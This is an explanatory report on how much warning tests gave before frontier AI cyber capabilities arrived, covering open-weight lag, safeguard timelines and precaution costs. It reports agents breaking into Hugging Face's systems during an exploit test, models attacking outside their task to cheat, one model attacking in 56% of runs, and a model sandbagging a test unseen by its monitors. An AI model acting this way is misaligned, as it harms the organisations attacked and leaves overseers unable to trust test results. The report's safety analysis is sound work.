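OpenAI's first High model in cyber came six months before the company announced that it could not rule out Critical, and nearly seven months before it confirmed that rating. By then, more than 13 months had passed since its first High model in biology, and it had not rated any model Critical in that domain. The difference fits the wide spread of difficulty in biology, but the evidence is rough because OpenAI chose where to set each level, and the gap between High and Critical may differ between the two domains.

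Six months is also the longest gap that Anthropic's policies have allowed, first between full rounds of tests and now between Risk Reports. A developer that tested only every six months could have missed the whole interval between High and Critical. Developers usually test each major model, which catches the change sooner but not necessarily before it happens. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August relied on tests from the previous few days. The company then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had built a model that might be Critical before it had all the development safeguards that this level requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August likewise lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

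Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows the company to act on a forecast. The threshold can be met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided automation is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". An earlier filing had said only that the company might do so imminently. The day before the new statement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, so a test of that model would not have triggered the decision.

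### The lag before anyone can download the ability

A second warning period begins when a closed model gains a dangerous ability and ends when an open-weight model gains the same ability. Until then, the developer can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI calls this preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. This warning is more reliable than a forecast based on easier tasks because a model has already demonstrated the ability.

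AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI treats the comparison on ranges such as The Last Ones as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

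By December, the lag had changed little, but the open models had become much more capable. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released its model in October, about four months later, and the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. Mythos Preview, the slightly weaker predecessor of Mythos 5, dates from 7 April. As measured on ranges, an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release therefore became freely available in about seven months.

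The same comparison might give a longer lag for exploits. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also delay the development of exploit abilities in open models.

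Moonshot then cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 used ranges, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally good at writing exploits. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, which may restore some of the missing skill.

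Several things make the lag an uncertain guide to the time available:

- AISI can measure it only after an open model has caught up. In July it warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
- AISI didn't tune its tests to the open models, so it probably understated them slightly and overstated the lag.
- The count starts at a closed model's release, though the developer may have had the model for longer. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

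A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts. AISI spent about $85 on a 100-million-token range attempt with Opus 4.6, and estimated that one would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. More attempts can make up for a low success rate, but they won't help with an obstacle the model can never pass.

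### How long responses took

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Strengthening GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, from the August announcement to release | 27 days |
| Anthropic's longest wait before publishing details of a flaw it has reported | 135 days |
| Designing, building and securing Zero Energy | 5 months |
| Building Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks | 7.5 months |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |

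OpenAI could work quickly on Astra because it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every release since February. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so the company also relies on filters and monitoring.

Safeguards that need new research take longer. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October as the completion date, almost three months ahead of schedule. The work still took longer than cyber models took to go from High to Critical, and longer than the open-weight lag that AISI measured in July.

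Legislation is even slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any of the models in this comparison existed, and the law entered into force in August 2024. California moved faster in 2025, taking about nine months from introduction to signature to pass SB 53, a law on the safety practices of frontier developers. In October 2026, the month after OpenAI released its first Critical model, the US Congress was still receiving proposals. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a draft in which Anthropic suggested when the government should be able to block a model.

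If two capability levels are six months apart, no legislature can pass a law in between. Governments can use the time to run tests and give advice, as AISI and the NCSC did with Zero Energy, but any legal power to delay a release has to exist beforehand.

### What the restricted release of Mythos Preview gained

Anthropic tried to lengthen the warning by first giving Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues write that the aim was to let these groups start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. The model had found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

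Checking the reports was one bottleneck. To avoid flooding maintainers, Anthropic had security professionals confirm each serious flaw before reporting it. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed. Carlini and colleagues think Anthropic may eventually have to relax this review. Models can find flaws much faster than people can confirm and fix them, so extra months of warning help only to the extent that people can speed up that work.

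Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

Defenders had more time before open-weight models caught up. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting it. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August, 11 weeks before 4 November, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro. For flaws reported after 22 June, the deadline fell after 4 November. The programme could therefore protect software against freely available models if maintainers received the reports early and users installed the fixes. Users who delayed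 were at greater risk, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

It is hard to know how many attacks all this prevented. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence that the restriction was less urgent than Anthropic suggested. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and when Epoch AI later compared the two models, it placed Mythos Preview several months ahead. A few weeks without a catastrophe would also be likely even if the risk over several years were considerable.

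### Whether tests gave notice of real incidents

The first widely reported cyberattack carried out mostly by AI took place in September 2025. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

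Tests of separate skills gave some warning, as AISI had seen the first successes on expert-level hacking tasks about five months before the campaign. Tests of whole attacks gave no warning, since no model completed The Last Ones until seven months after the campaign. OpenAI's first High rating for cyber capability also came about five months too late. The attackers didn't need a model that could do everything, because they could make the difficult decisions themselves. For misuse by skilled people, success on the separate skills is therefore the sign to act on.

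In two other cases, the incidents happened during testing. According to SC Media, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic later raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", partly because of these attacks. By early August, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer.

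ExploitGym had already shown that models could write exploits, but it was not designed to test whether they would attack something outside the task. OpenAI built a test for that only after the incident. It gave models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for the public would have prevented the incident. Testers therefore need protections in place before they know the result of a dangerous-capability test.

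Companies and governments had more notice of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September 2026. Many of those attackers used cheap open-weight models, and AISI had warned in July that such models were catching up.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Anthropic introduced its safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for proof that they were needed. The results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out nine months later and showed no clear benefit for beginners from models of about that generation. The safeguards may therefore have prevented little harm in their first months, but they were already in place when newer models began to give better advice.

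Precautions cost money and inconvenience people with legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including interruptions to defensive security work and to tasks not directly connected to hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that monitoring for misaligned actions uses significant computing power. Blocking defenders is especially harmful because they most need the warning time. OpenAI is therefore giving selected defenders wider access, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

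A simple calculation shows how likely the harm has to be before a precaution pays for itself:

break-even reduction in the chance of harm = cost of the precaution / size of the harm

Epoch AI puts the cost of Project Glasswing at more than $100 million, and Anthropic's draft for Congress uses $1 billion in damage as one of its limits for blocking a model. If the programme cost $100 million and could prevent only one $1 billion attack, it would have to reduce the chance of that attack by 10 percentage points to break even. For a $10 billion attack, one percentage point would be enough. The calculation leaves out deaths, which are hard to measure in money, and the benefit of fixing flaws that human attackers could also have used.

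Delay also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue. For this reason, Anthropic no longer commits to its strictest standards unilaterally, but it can still accept some delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is longer than OpenAI took to prepare Astra for release, but much shorter than most of the other responses in the table took.

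Waiting for clearer test results may also become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test, could do so without its monitors noticing. The model did this only under instruction, but a low score from such a model is now weaker evidence of safety.

The case for acting early is strongest when a mistake is hard to reverse. A company can relax the safeguards on a closed model within days if they prove unnecessary, and tighten them if they prove too weak. It can do neither after publishing a model's weights, so it has to settle doubtful cases before release.
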